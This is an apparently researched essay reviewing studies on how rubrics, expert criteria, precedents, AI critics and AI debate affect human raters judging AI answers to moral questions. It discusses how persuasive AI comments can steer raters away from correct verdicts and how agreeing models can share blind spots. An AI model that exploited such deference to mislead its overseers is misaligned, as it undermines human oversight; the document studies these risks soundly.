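A rubric may also make raters less likely to notice anything it doesn't mention. Researchers could test this by planting some flaws that the rubric covers and some that it doesn't, then giving the rubric to only half of the raters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rubric raises detection of covered flaws from 60% to 90% but lowers detection of the others from 50% to 30%. Raters with the rubric would then catch more flaws overall only if it covered more than 40% of the flaws in the data. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for moral flaws in AI answers.

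### Why detailed instructions raise agreement

The effect of instructions on agreement is much better documented. For *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, gave each group different instructions, and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
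|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Same as control | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Descriptive annotation records what annotators believe, while prescriptive annotation has them apply a belief someone else wrote down. The control group also had to apply criteria, but it was given only a short definition, and its members agreed no more often than people giving their own opinions. The detailed guidelines therefore seem to have produced the agreement.

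As with the politeness guideline, the rise in agreement shows that people can follow a detailed rule, but not that the rule is right. Suppose 40 of the 200 posts contain a slur that the writer uses about her own group. Under one company's guidelines, all 40 are hateful, and under another's, none are. If annotators followed each set equally well, both companies could report 94% agreement, although their annotators would give opposite labels to nearly all of the 40 posts.

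Röttger and colleagues recommend prescriptive guidelines for a company that wants a model to apply its content policy, and descriptive questions for a researcher who wants to know what people think. They don't claim that prescriptive labels are truer. They complain that most datasets follow neither approach properly, so nobody can tell whether a disagreement is a mistake or a difference of opinion. They also point out that an outsider can read a written rule, such as the politeness guideline, and object to it, which is much harder when raters just share a taste for politeness.

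Instructions can sometimes also correct a bias. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues found racial bias in hate speech labels and used targeted prompts to reduce it, though not completely. This is better evidence of improvement than a rise in kappa, because the prompts could be checked against a specific fault.

### Reporting features and judging violations

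The scoring formula also relies on the assumption that if raters report an answer's features accurately, adding up the weights will give the verdict they would have reached themselves. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this can fail even with very simple rules.

They invented four codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in the case of meals. For each code they collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people judged each item in each of two conditions:

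- In the factual condition, people marked which of the three features were present, without knowing about the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person marked any of them.
- In the normative condition, people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision.

The two conditions should have produced the same verdicts, because the rule depended only on the features. But the factual condition produced more verdicts of violation under all four codes. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference between the conditions was statistically significant for 38% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

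Part of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the features. One "yes" out of three is enough for a violation, so if people wrongly mark each feature 5% of the time, about 14% of items with none of the features will count as violations. This can't explain the whole gap, because people in the normative condition also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. That comparison isn't perfect either, since someone who has just decided that a dog is allowed has little reason to then mark it as large. Telling people in the factual condition the purpose of the features, such as checking that clothes suit an office or school, didn't remove the gap.

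Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether someone has broken a rule. Wrongly calling a dog large is a factual mistake, but wrongly finding a violation may harm the dog's owner. On this view, even Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive group answered a factual question, because its members classified posts without deciding whether anyone had broken a rule.

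The difference carried over to AI models. Models trained on the factual labels predicted people's direct verdicts less accurately than models trained on those verdicts, and wrongly found more violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20–40% random errors to the training labels or removing 50–95% of the training data.

"Accuracy" here means matching what people said when they judged violations directly, so the experiment can't show which verdicts were better. The more lenient group may have been making sensible allowances or failing to enforce a clear rule. But in some moral cases an allowance is plainly right. In the overdose version of the phone question, a good answer would tell the user to check his partner's messages to find out which pills she took, because that could save her life. A conscientious rater would have to report that the answer encourages him to read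 her messages without her consent, and it would lose three points.

### Criteria written by moral philosophers

Experts would probably write a better rubric than the five lines above. *MoReBench* (2025) is the most ambitious attempt so far, with 23,018 criteria for judging how AI models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat a friend's unappealing meal. In others, an AI system has to decide what to do itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

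The researchers recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy. About 64% had doctorates, including law doctorates, and the rest had a bachelor's or master's degree and relevant professional experience. Just over half were from the United States and 74% were men. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria, each meant to test a single aspect of the reasoning, and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert could then edit or add to the list, and the research team reviewed the result.

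The experts sorted their criteria under five headings:

| Heading | What the criteria check | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Whether the reasoning finds the relevant considerations | 39% |
| Logical process | Whether it explains how they bear on one another | 24% |
| Helpful outcome | Whether it clarifies the available actions and their implications | 16% |
| Clear process | Whether it sets out its steps clearly | 13% |
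| Harmless outcome | Whether it avoids illegal or harmful advice | 8% |

As with the phone rubric, a response scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse.

The researchers tested the criteria in two ways that are relevant to raters. First, two experts independently checked whether responses from three AI models met the criteria for 100 dilemmas, and they agreed well (kappa = 0.75). Second, other experts wrote high-quality arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, and the two sides scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). This suggests that the rubric rewards good reasoning without favouring one conclusion, which is a real strength, but a test with only 30 dilemmas could have missed a moderate bias.

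Both sets of expert arguments also fell well short of a perfect score, unsurprisingly, since a response has to cover about 23 points on average to satisfy every criterion. The method favours responses that cover many points, though a friend with good judgement might answer the phone question in three sentences. In several families of AI models, the smallest one scored highest, possibly because it spelled out more of its reasoning. The researchers therefore also report a score adjusted for length, which halves the result for a model whose responses average 2,000 characters instead of 1,000. This adjustment discourages padding but doesn't identify which points were worth making.

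*MoReBench* also has a separate set of 150 dilemmas whose criteria follow a single moral theory, such as Kant's or Bentham's. These theories sometimes conflict on what to do, so at least some of the criteria must be wrong, however carefully the experts wrote them.

### What happened when the criteria became more general

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the criteria partly explain the AI models' unimpressive scores. The benchmark's instructions required each criterion to describe something that most good responses would include, not a step in one argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against this requirement and rewrite those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced each rewrite. Together they changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%, and every model's score rose.

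| | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |
| Highest score (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Lowest score (Claude Sonnet 4) | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model | 69.7 | 89.0 |

Zhu and Lazar also compared human-written criteria with AI-written ones that made the same or nearly the same point. Across 5,181 such pairs, responses met the human version 81.4% of the time and the AI version 89.4%. The human versions often contained extra conditions. For the phone question, the AI version might be "considers whether the partner has consented" and the human version "honestly considers whether the partner has consented and explains how this affects the couple's trust". If an answer does only half of what the human version requires, one rater may tick the box and another may not, because each is again using her own standard.

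This is good evidence that many of the criteria broke the benchmark's own instructions. It is weaker evidence that the new ones are better, because scores rise whenever criteria become easier to meet. If the only criterion for the phone question were "mentions privacy", nearly every answer would get full marks. Under the rewritten criteria, the gap between the highest and lowest model scores also shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. The small models may reason almost as well as the large ones about these dilemmas, or the rewriting may have removed the hard part of some criteria. An answer can mention consent, for example, without explaining why it still matters when someone suspects an affair.

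The expert arguments can be used to test this. For *MoReBench*, experts also wrote deliberately poor and middling arguments on the same 30 dilemmas. If the rewritten criteria separate these from the good arguments as well as the originals did, the rewriting removed needless detail, but if the poor arguments now score about as well as the good ones, it removed something important.

Rubrics can also be incomplete. When Zhu and Lazar had AI models write their own rubrics, the leading models' rubrics captured 84–89% of the content of the human ones. In a comparison on 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the AI rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the human rubrics. Many of the AI models' extra points were about framing the dilemma fairly or suggesting practical steps, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some readers won't count these as moral considerations. Still, both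 AI models and pairs of experts working on a dilemma evidently miss some relevant points.

Zhu and Lazar also concede that this kind of rubric can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it. The answer with the threat has this fault, since it respects the partner's wishes about her phone but ignores her wishes about her friends.

### Doctors with written criteria

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a written criterion, even though medicine has more settled knowledge than ethics. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests AI models' answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. To check the grading, physicians judged whether answers met 34 of these criteria, and HealthBench reported that they agreed with one another between 55% and 75% of the time.

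Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion. They said "met" 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of only about 0.36, if every case is treated as having two graders, as 94% did. Shafiei and colleagues' annotators reached roughly the same kappa when they judged which option was right in everyday dilemmas.

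The wording of the criteria doesn't seem to be the main problem. Differences between criteria accounted for only about 4–7% of the variation in physicians' disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for more of a value judgement, but this explained very little of the disagreement. The AI models that classified the criteria also agreed only moderately with one another.

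Missing information mattered more. Another group of physicians had labelled some of the health questions according to why they were uncertain:

| Type of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge doesn't settle the question | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Hard medical questions didn't divide the physicians more than easy ones, possibly because a criterion can be whether an answer admits the uncertainty, and physicians can agree on that without knowing what is wrong with the patient. Similarly, two raters could agree that an answer takes both the user's worry and his partner's privacy seriously, even if they would weigh the two differently.

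If the same is true of moral questions, stating whether the couple share their passcodes might increase agreement more than rewriting the rubric. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained. Some of it may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, which can't be measured here because no physician judged the same case twice.

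### Clearing up vague rules with examples

Companies usually discover that a rule is vague when raters start disagreeing about it. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2022) proposes a three-stage workflow that looks for ambiguities earlier. Workers first read the instructions and search for examples that the instructions don't settle. The person who set the task then labels some of those examples and adds them to the instructions. Workers begin labelling only after that.

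In image-labelling experiments, this made the labels more accurate. With the phone rubric, a rater might find an answer that says "think about how she'd feel if she woke up" and be unsure whether it points out that she hasn't agreed to a search. The company can decide, and every rater will then treat similar answers alike. But accuracy here means matching what the company wants, so raters will apply a bad decision as consistently as a good one. The method also depends on raters noticing gaps in the rubric, and they would probably spot an unclear phrase sooner than a missing criterion about threats.

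In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang, who also developed *Judgment Sieve*, replace rules with precedents. Raters see similar past cases and how they were decided, then judge the new case by comparison. In most of the groups tested, this matched the group's own judgements more closely than written rules did. This helps if the aim is to represent a community, but it doesn't show that the community is right.

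Precedents can preserve exceptions that a short rule leaves out. A rater who had seen the overdose case would know that the ban on reading messages isn't absolute, but she would still have to decide whether a new case is more like that one or the original. For example, a user who says his partner "hasn't been herself lately" and wants to check her phone might be worried about her safety or about an affair.

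Matched pairs might make especially good precedents, though this has not been tested. A company could show raters the original phone question and its verdict alongside the version in which the couple have agreed to read each other's messages, which gets the opposite verdict. Since only the agreement differs, raters would see that consent changed the verdict. If they saw only the original question and its verdict, they might conclude that advising someone to read a partner's messages is always wrong.

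### What rules leave to the rater

Some AI companies have published their rules. In 2022, DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with 23 rules, including one against pretending to be human. Raters tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. This was an early attempt to replace a broad question about harm with narrower ones. In 2024, OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave, and said it intended to use the document as guidance for raters. It includes example conversations, which can serve as precedents.

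Raters don't necessarily see a public document of this kind, and companies say much less about what raters do see. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) relied on 2022 papers from Anthropic and OpenAI to describe how the companies had instructed or selected raters.

Even complete guidelines would leave raters with decisions to make. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that every comparison requires interpretation, because principles such as avoiding harm and respecting free speech don't specify what to do when they conflict. A rater who knows that she should support the user and respect other people's privacy still has to decide which matters more in the phone example.

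Buyl and colleagues call this freedom discretion, and they measured it in two public datasets of human preferences about safety. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o judge which of two responses each principle favoured. At least two principles conflicted in 15–20% of the comparisons. In the rest, either every principle that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

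When principles conflict, researchers can count how often raters side with each one. If privacy and helpfulness favour different answers in 50 comparisons, and raters choose the more private answer in 35 of them, they favour privacy 70% of the time. A company could compare such figures with the priorities it intended. In an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, raters tended to prioritise rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism over being helpful or protecting free speech, though they didn't side with any principle every time.

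These priorities may not survive training. Buyl and colleagues compared how raters and models ranked the principles. The reward models they trained on the Anthropic data put 14–21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the raters. Language models trained with those reward models did so for 44–71% of pairs, no better than before the training. The study measured the language models' priorities by asking the models to choose between two responses, and they might show different priorities in the answers they write.

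Buyl and colleagues also found that when all the principles with a preference favoured the same response, raters chose the other response in 28.9% of comparisons in the Anthropic dataset and 14.4% in the second dataset. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh, because the raters had not been given these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. GPT-4o's own choices went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but GPT-4o had also judged which response each principle favoured.

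A rater may also have a good reason that isn't in the rubric. If the phone rubric were the only standard, preferring the plain answer to the one that scored 100 would count as arbitrary, even though the rater might have noticed the threat. A company that discarded such choices as errors would lose its best evidence that the rubric needs another criterion.

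## Does AI critique help raters see moral flaws or steer their verdicts?

An AI model reviewing a specific answer might flag a problem the rubric's author didn't anticipate, such as the advice to threaten the partner, which appeared in the answer that scored 100. The rater reads the model's comments before giving her verdict. Unlike extra time, the comments can show her what the warm answer leaves out.

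Suppose a critic model writes one of these comments on the warm answer:

- "The answer never mentions whether his partner has agreed to this."
- "This answer is unethical."

A rater can check the comment about the partner by rereading the answer, but she still has to decide how much the omission matters. The comment that the answer is unethical doesn't point to anything she can check, so she can only accept or reject it. If the critic writes confidently, she may accept it without noticing anything new.

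Either comment could lead her to choose the plain answer, so her verdict doesn't show whether she saw the flaw or deferred to the critic. A matched pair could show this if the critic makes the same comments in the version where the couple have agreed to read each other's messages. A rater who cares about consent will then switch to the warm answer, while one who defers to the critic will stay with the plain one.

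A critic can also steer raters towards one answer with true comments, by listing the omissions of only the other answer. Here, the critic could equally have pointed out that the plain answer doesn't acknowledge the user's worry.

### Finding flaws in summaries and code

The best evidence that critique helps people see flaws comes from OpenAI's early experiments, which were not about morality. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries of longer texts. Some summaries contained a hard-to-spot flaw that the writer had included deliberately. People worked alone or with eight AI-written comments, which they could use, edit or ignore.

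People found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with the AI's critiques. Because the flaws were planted, the increase shows that people detected more flaws, not just that they agreed with the AI more.

The comments also led people to make more mistaken criticisms. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't, but people with help made many more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. People with help also gave lower ratings, with the average for the AI model's summaries falling from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of that drop was probably deserved, but most of the extra criticisms were minor, and someone who has just read eight complaints may mark down a decent summary.

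Saunders and colleagues report a less encouraging result in an appendix, from a task closer to what raters do in preference training. They had first tried using critiques to help people choose between answers, and measured accuracy against the verdicts of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people made the choices significantly more accurate, but the gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The model was weak by current standards, and measuring agreement with unassisted people can miss cases where a critique reveals something all five overlooked. Still, finding more flaws doesn't necessarily help a rater choose, because both answers usually have some.

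In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written code and described each one, so the researchers could check whether a reviewer had caught it. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

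CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than people did. Contractors who corrected its drafts wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided contractors. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how readily CriticGPT reported problems, but when it reported more, it generally caught more real bugs and listed more nonexistent ones. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

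They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

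CriticGPT affected this apparent fourfold improvement in two ways. It selected the answers for review, and the reviewers then read its critiques. Since nobody had planted flaws in these answers, we can't tell from the figures which problems reviewers saw for themselves and which they accepted only because CriticGPT reported them.

### What a rater can check

Critique relies on an assumption, stated by Saunders and colleagues, that judging a criticism is easier than judging the whole answer. This is often true of code. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a program should open files only from a folder called "safedir", but it checks only whether the file's path begins with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around the check with a similarly named folder. A contractor who would never have thought of this could test it by creating a folder called "safedir2". Someone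 reviewing a summary can similarly check a criticism against the original text.

Moral criticism is more mixed. A critic could make any of these comments about the warm answer:

| Comment | How a rater could check it |
|---|---|
| It never mentions whether the partner has agreed | Reread the answer |
| She will probably trust him less if she finds out | Ask a counsellor or look for research on couples |
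| His suspicion doesn't justify reading her messages | Decide the phone question herself |

The assumption fails for the last comment, because the rater can't judge it without answering the moral question the critique was supposed to help with. She might still find the comment useful if it gave a reason she hadn't considered, but she would have to weigh that reason herself.

The same difficulty affects training a moral critic. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when the code had no known bug, and McAleese and colleagues got much worse critics when they trained only on such code. A company that asked raters which moral critiques they preferred, without knowing what was wrong with the answers, could get a critic that writes whatever raters find convincing. It could instead plant moral flaws, for example by deleting the sentence about consent from a sound answer, and reward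 the critic for noticing them. That would at least teach the critic to find the kinds of flaw the company already recognises.

### One AI adviser or two

A single critic might mislead raters, so a natural remedy is to add another that argues the opposite. In AI debate, two models defend opposing answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that lying will be harder than exposing a lie.

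Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptics. Each judge decided whether a claim was true, went through three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and then decided again. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

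| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before single adviser | Correct after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, but this gap is so large because the single adviser made those judges less accurate. Sceptical judges improved with either method, and the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant for them.

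In the single-adviser sessions, judges switched 75% of the time when the adviser correctly argued against their first verdict. They also switched 51% of the time when the adviser argued against a first verdict that was right. So the judges had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, but a wrong adviser often still talked them out of a correct verdict.

These figures also make it possible to estimate how good a single adviser needs to be. Across all the sessions, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the adviser is right with probability c, then

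judges' accuracy = 0.84c + 0.37(1 − c)

An adviser that is right 52% of the time barely changes judges' accuracy. At 70% it does as well as the debate did, and at 90% it would raise their accuracy to about 79%. This assumes that people would respond the same way to a more reliable adviser, but it suggests that a single good critic could be better than a debate. A company could measure c for claims about COVID-19 with the experts' labels. For the phone question, it would need an independent standard, which it usually lacks.

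Debate also has an advantage on true-or-false claims, because one of the two sides must be right. But two models could defend the warm and plain answers when both are seriously flawed. They could also argue about whether suspicion justifies a search when neither can cite anything that settles it.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, object that debate rewards models for being persuasive. In their alternative, two models that disagree look for the premise or step of reasoning that divides them. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or run out of turns, and a less capable judge makes the final decision. On expert-level exam questions, with AI models as judges, this method gave 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for debate.

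The method assumes that there is a correct answer, that at least one adviser starts with it, and that both advisers reason honestly. It also assumes that the judge nearly always accepts whatever the advisers agree on, so that roughly

accuracy = P(advisers agree on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × P(the judge then picks correctly)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advisers agree on the right answer 50% of the time, agree on a wrong one 20% of the time and otherwise still disagree. A judge who guesses when they disagree will be right 65% of the time. But she will almost never correct the 20% of cases in which they agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". Similar models may well share moral blind spots, and a rater who sees two of them agree has less reason to check the answer herself.

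Looking for the crux could still help on moral questions, even without a correct answer. On the phone question, the advisers might find that one had assumed the couple share their passcodes, as Ben did. Or they might find that they accept the same facts but disagree about how heavily suspicion should weigh against privacy. The rater would then know whether she was missing a fact or had a moral choice to make.

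### Arguments that blur the difference between right and wrong

Persuasive comments can make raters worse at telling answers apart, even on questions about everyday life. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had people rate how plausible an answer was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). In one example, the question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that bedrooms are quiet and private, and its argument against was that people in many households share them.

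Palta and colleagues took the accepted answer and a wrong answer to each of 100 questions from two collections, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. They showed people each answer with an argument for it, an argument against it or both, and compared the ratings with earlier ones from people who saw no argument. An argument against the accepted answer lowered its rating by 1.39 points for social situations and 1.08 for general knowledge. An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by nearly half a point.

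Discernment here means rating accepted answers higher than wrong ones, so the gap between the two is more informative than either change alone. The gaps below follow from the average ratings that Palta and colleagues report:

| What people saw | Gap, social situations | Gap, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Argument for the answer | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Argument against the answer | 0.9 | 1.3 |
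| Both arguments | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The gap shrank in every case. Even arguments in favour narrowed it, partly by lowering the ratings of accepted answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that people may become suspicious when someone defends the obvious. The arguments supplied no new evidence about the situation, only possibilities that people could have imagined themselves, so people had little reason to change their ratings this much.

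GPT-4o was instructed to argue for a particular side, which a company wouldn't normally tell its critic to do. The questions were also about common sense rather than morality, and the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. But people should find it fairly easy to resist a bad argument about where someone might listen to the radio, and it would be surprising if they were much better at resisting one about whether suspicion justifies a search.

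### The same suggestion to every rater

If every rater reads the same comment, a mistake in it can affect all of them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose five raters judge independently, each is right about 70% of the time, and the better answer comes first half the time. The company then shows all of them the answer a critic prefers. The critic is also right 70% of the time, and each rater follows it in 80% of cases and otherwise relies on her own judgement.

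| | Accuracy, one rater | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the critic | 70% | 58% | 0.16 | 84% |
| With the critic | 70% | 85% | 0.70 | 71% |

Each rater is as accurate as before, but the raters agree far more often because they now share the critic's mistakes. Their majority verdict is much less accurate, because when the critic is wrong, typically four of the five raters follow it and outvote the other. As with the politeness guideline, kappa alone would make this look like a success.

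Some evidence suggests that people follow AI suggestions closely enough for steering to be a concern. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave crowdworkers AI-suggested labels for a subjective task. The suggestions made the workers more confident but not faster. The workers adopted many of them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. The study doesn't show that the new labels were worse, since the task had no single right answer.

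Schroeder and colleagues also found that AI models scored higher against labels that people had produced with AI help. A company could make the same mistake with a moral critic. If it shows raters the critic's comments and then tests the critic against their verdicts, the score partly reflects the critic's influence on the raters. The company needs verdicts from raters who haven't read the comments or, better still, a set of planted flaws.

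In their discussion of code, McAleese and colleagues mention a related risk that critics may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones, which could make the training data worse. A reward model can average out raters' unrelated mistakes, but it will learn a mistake that nearly all of them make in the same direction.

### Is the critic a good moral judge?

A critic can notice that an answer never mentions the partner without having good moral judgement, but it needs some judgement to recognise that this omission matters more than, say, the answer's length. Companies might try to develop that judgement by training a model to argue well about moral questions.

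In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each forcing a choice between two duties. The model wrote eight arguments at a time from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs and picked the better one in each pair, and training made arguments like the winners more likely.

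The model's answers became more decisive, with more uses of "must" and "should" and fewer caveats. Its moral judgement did not improve in the same way:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
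| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Siding with the storyteller matters especially in the phone question because only the suspicious man is speaking. A critic with this habit might praise the warm answer for supporting him, but take his partner's side if she had written in to ask whether he may read her messages. Swapping the order of the answers wouldn't change the critic's verdict, so that consistency check wouldn't reveal the problem.

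The model was also fairly good at recognizing which human-written arguments people prefer. When it chose consistently between two, it picked the one people rated higher about 80% of the time. But rewarding good arguments didn't improve its verdicts. The experiment used one small model, trained once in each configuration, and nobody evaluated the arguments it wrote after training. A larger model might do better, but a company shouldn't choose a critic just because it argues well and sticks to its verdicts.

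A company also can't judge a critic by whether people like what it writes. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of explanations of why an act was right or wrong. One such act was wearing a ripped T-shirt and shorts to one's mother's funeral. A person wrote one explanation in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other. Participants who didn't know this generally rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent.

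When the researchers told participants that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, participants identified it about 80% of the time, most often citing its word choice and length. These differences might also have influenced the earlier ratings. The study had no independent standard for judging the explanations, so it shows only that people found GPT-4's moral writing impressive. That is a reason to worry about its influence if its verdicts are sometimes wrong.

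Participants in another study favored AI responses less consistently. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2025) asked 230 people to evaluate yes-or-no verdicts, with reasons, from humans and from models in the GPT-3.5 family. Participants agreed more with the AI responses to dilemmas like the footbridge case, but more with the human responses to non-moral questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer.

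Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may want more careful reasoning when the stakes are high. But they averaged participants' agreement with the models' verdicts and with their reasons, so participants may simply have shared the verdicts. The models are also old, and two differed noticeably in how they judged the dilemmas.

Participants agreed less with responses they believed an AI had written, whatever the type of question. They identified the source correctly only 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other, so some of the responses they distrusted as AI-written came from humans. Believing that an AI wrote a response may have lowered their agreement, or they may have assumed that responses they disliked came from an AI. If the belief itself causes distrust, telling raters that a comment is AI-written might make them discount good and bad comments alike, which would reduce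 the critic's influence without improving the raters' discernment.

### Limiting the critic's influence

One safeguard is to have raters record a verdict before they see the critique. All of Rahman and colleagues' judges did this, and a wrong adviser still persuaded them to abandon about half of the correct verdicts it challenged. Because no comparison group skipped this step, the experiment doesn't show whether it made judges harder to mislead.

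As with discussion, recording raters' first verdicts at least shows the company which ones changed. Suppose 100 raters first choose the warm answer and 40 switch after reading a comment. If the comment pointed out the missing consent, the company can ask those 40 which part of the answer changed their minds. If the comment only called the warm answer unethical, the company might reasonably train on the first verdicts instead.

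Another safeguard is to give raters critiques of both answers, or arguments on both sides, but the evidence for this is mixed. Debate made Rahman and colleagues' judges more accurate, but Palta and colleagues' participants became worse at telling answers apart even when they saw an argument on each side. This may be because Rahman and colleagues' debaters cited sources and answered questions, in sessions that lasted about 11 minutes, while Palta and colleagues' participants read short arguments with nothing to look up. If so, a second argument helps mainly when people can check which one is right. But the tasks also differed in many other ways.

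Requiring the same number of comments on both answers can also mislead raters. If the critic must write three comments on each, it might point out that the warm answer ignores consent, risks the couple's trust and offers no alternatives. For the plain answer, it might have to complain about the tone, the length and a repeated word. A rater who counts complaints will think the answers are equally bad. It would be better to let the critic write nothing when it finds no important flaws.

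The best safeguard for this problem is to limit critiques to things the rater can check. The critic could quote the sentence it objects to, name a person the answer ignores, or point out a detail the user never gave, but it would leave out its overall verdict. A false comment would then do less damage, because a rater could check it against the text and reject it. None of the experiments described here compared checkable comments with bare opinions, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

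Limiting critiques to checkable facts would exclude some useful moral comments. For example, a rater may never have considered whether the user would accept the same treatment from his partner. The critique could include this as a question for the rater to answer, but the choice of questions would still influence her. If the questions covered only the partner's privacy and not the user's distress, she might verify every detail and still get a one-sided view of the case.

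Raters also have to check the AI's critiques. In the experiment with summaries, people edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. Many of the rest may have been fine, but a rater with a long queue has an incentive to accept a plausible comment without checking it. To identify raters who do this, a company could occasionally insert a false critique, such as a complaint that the plain answer never mentions the partner's consent, and see who marks the answer down for it.
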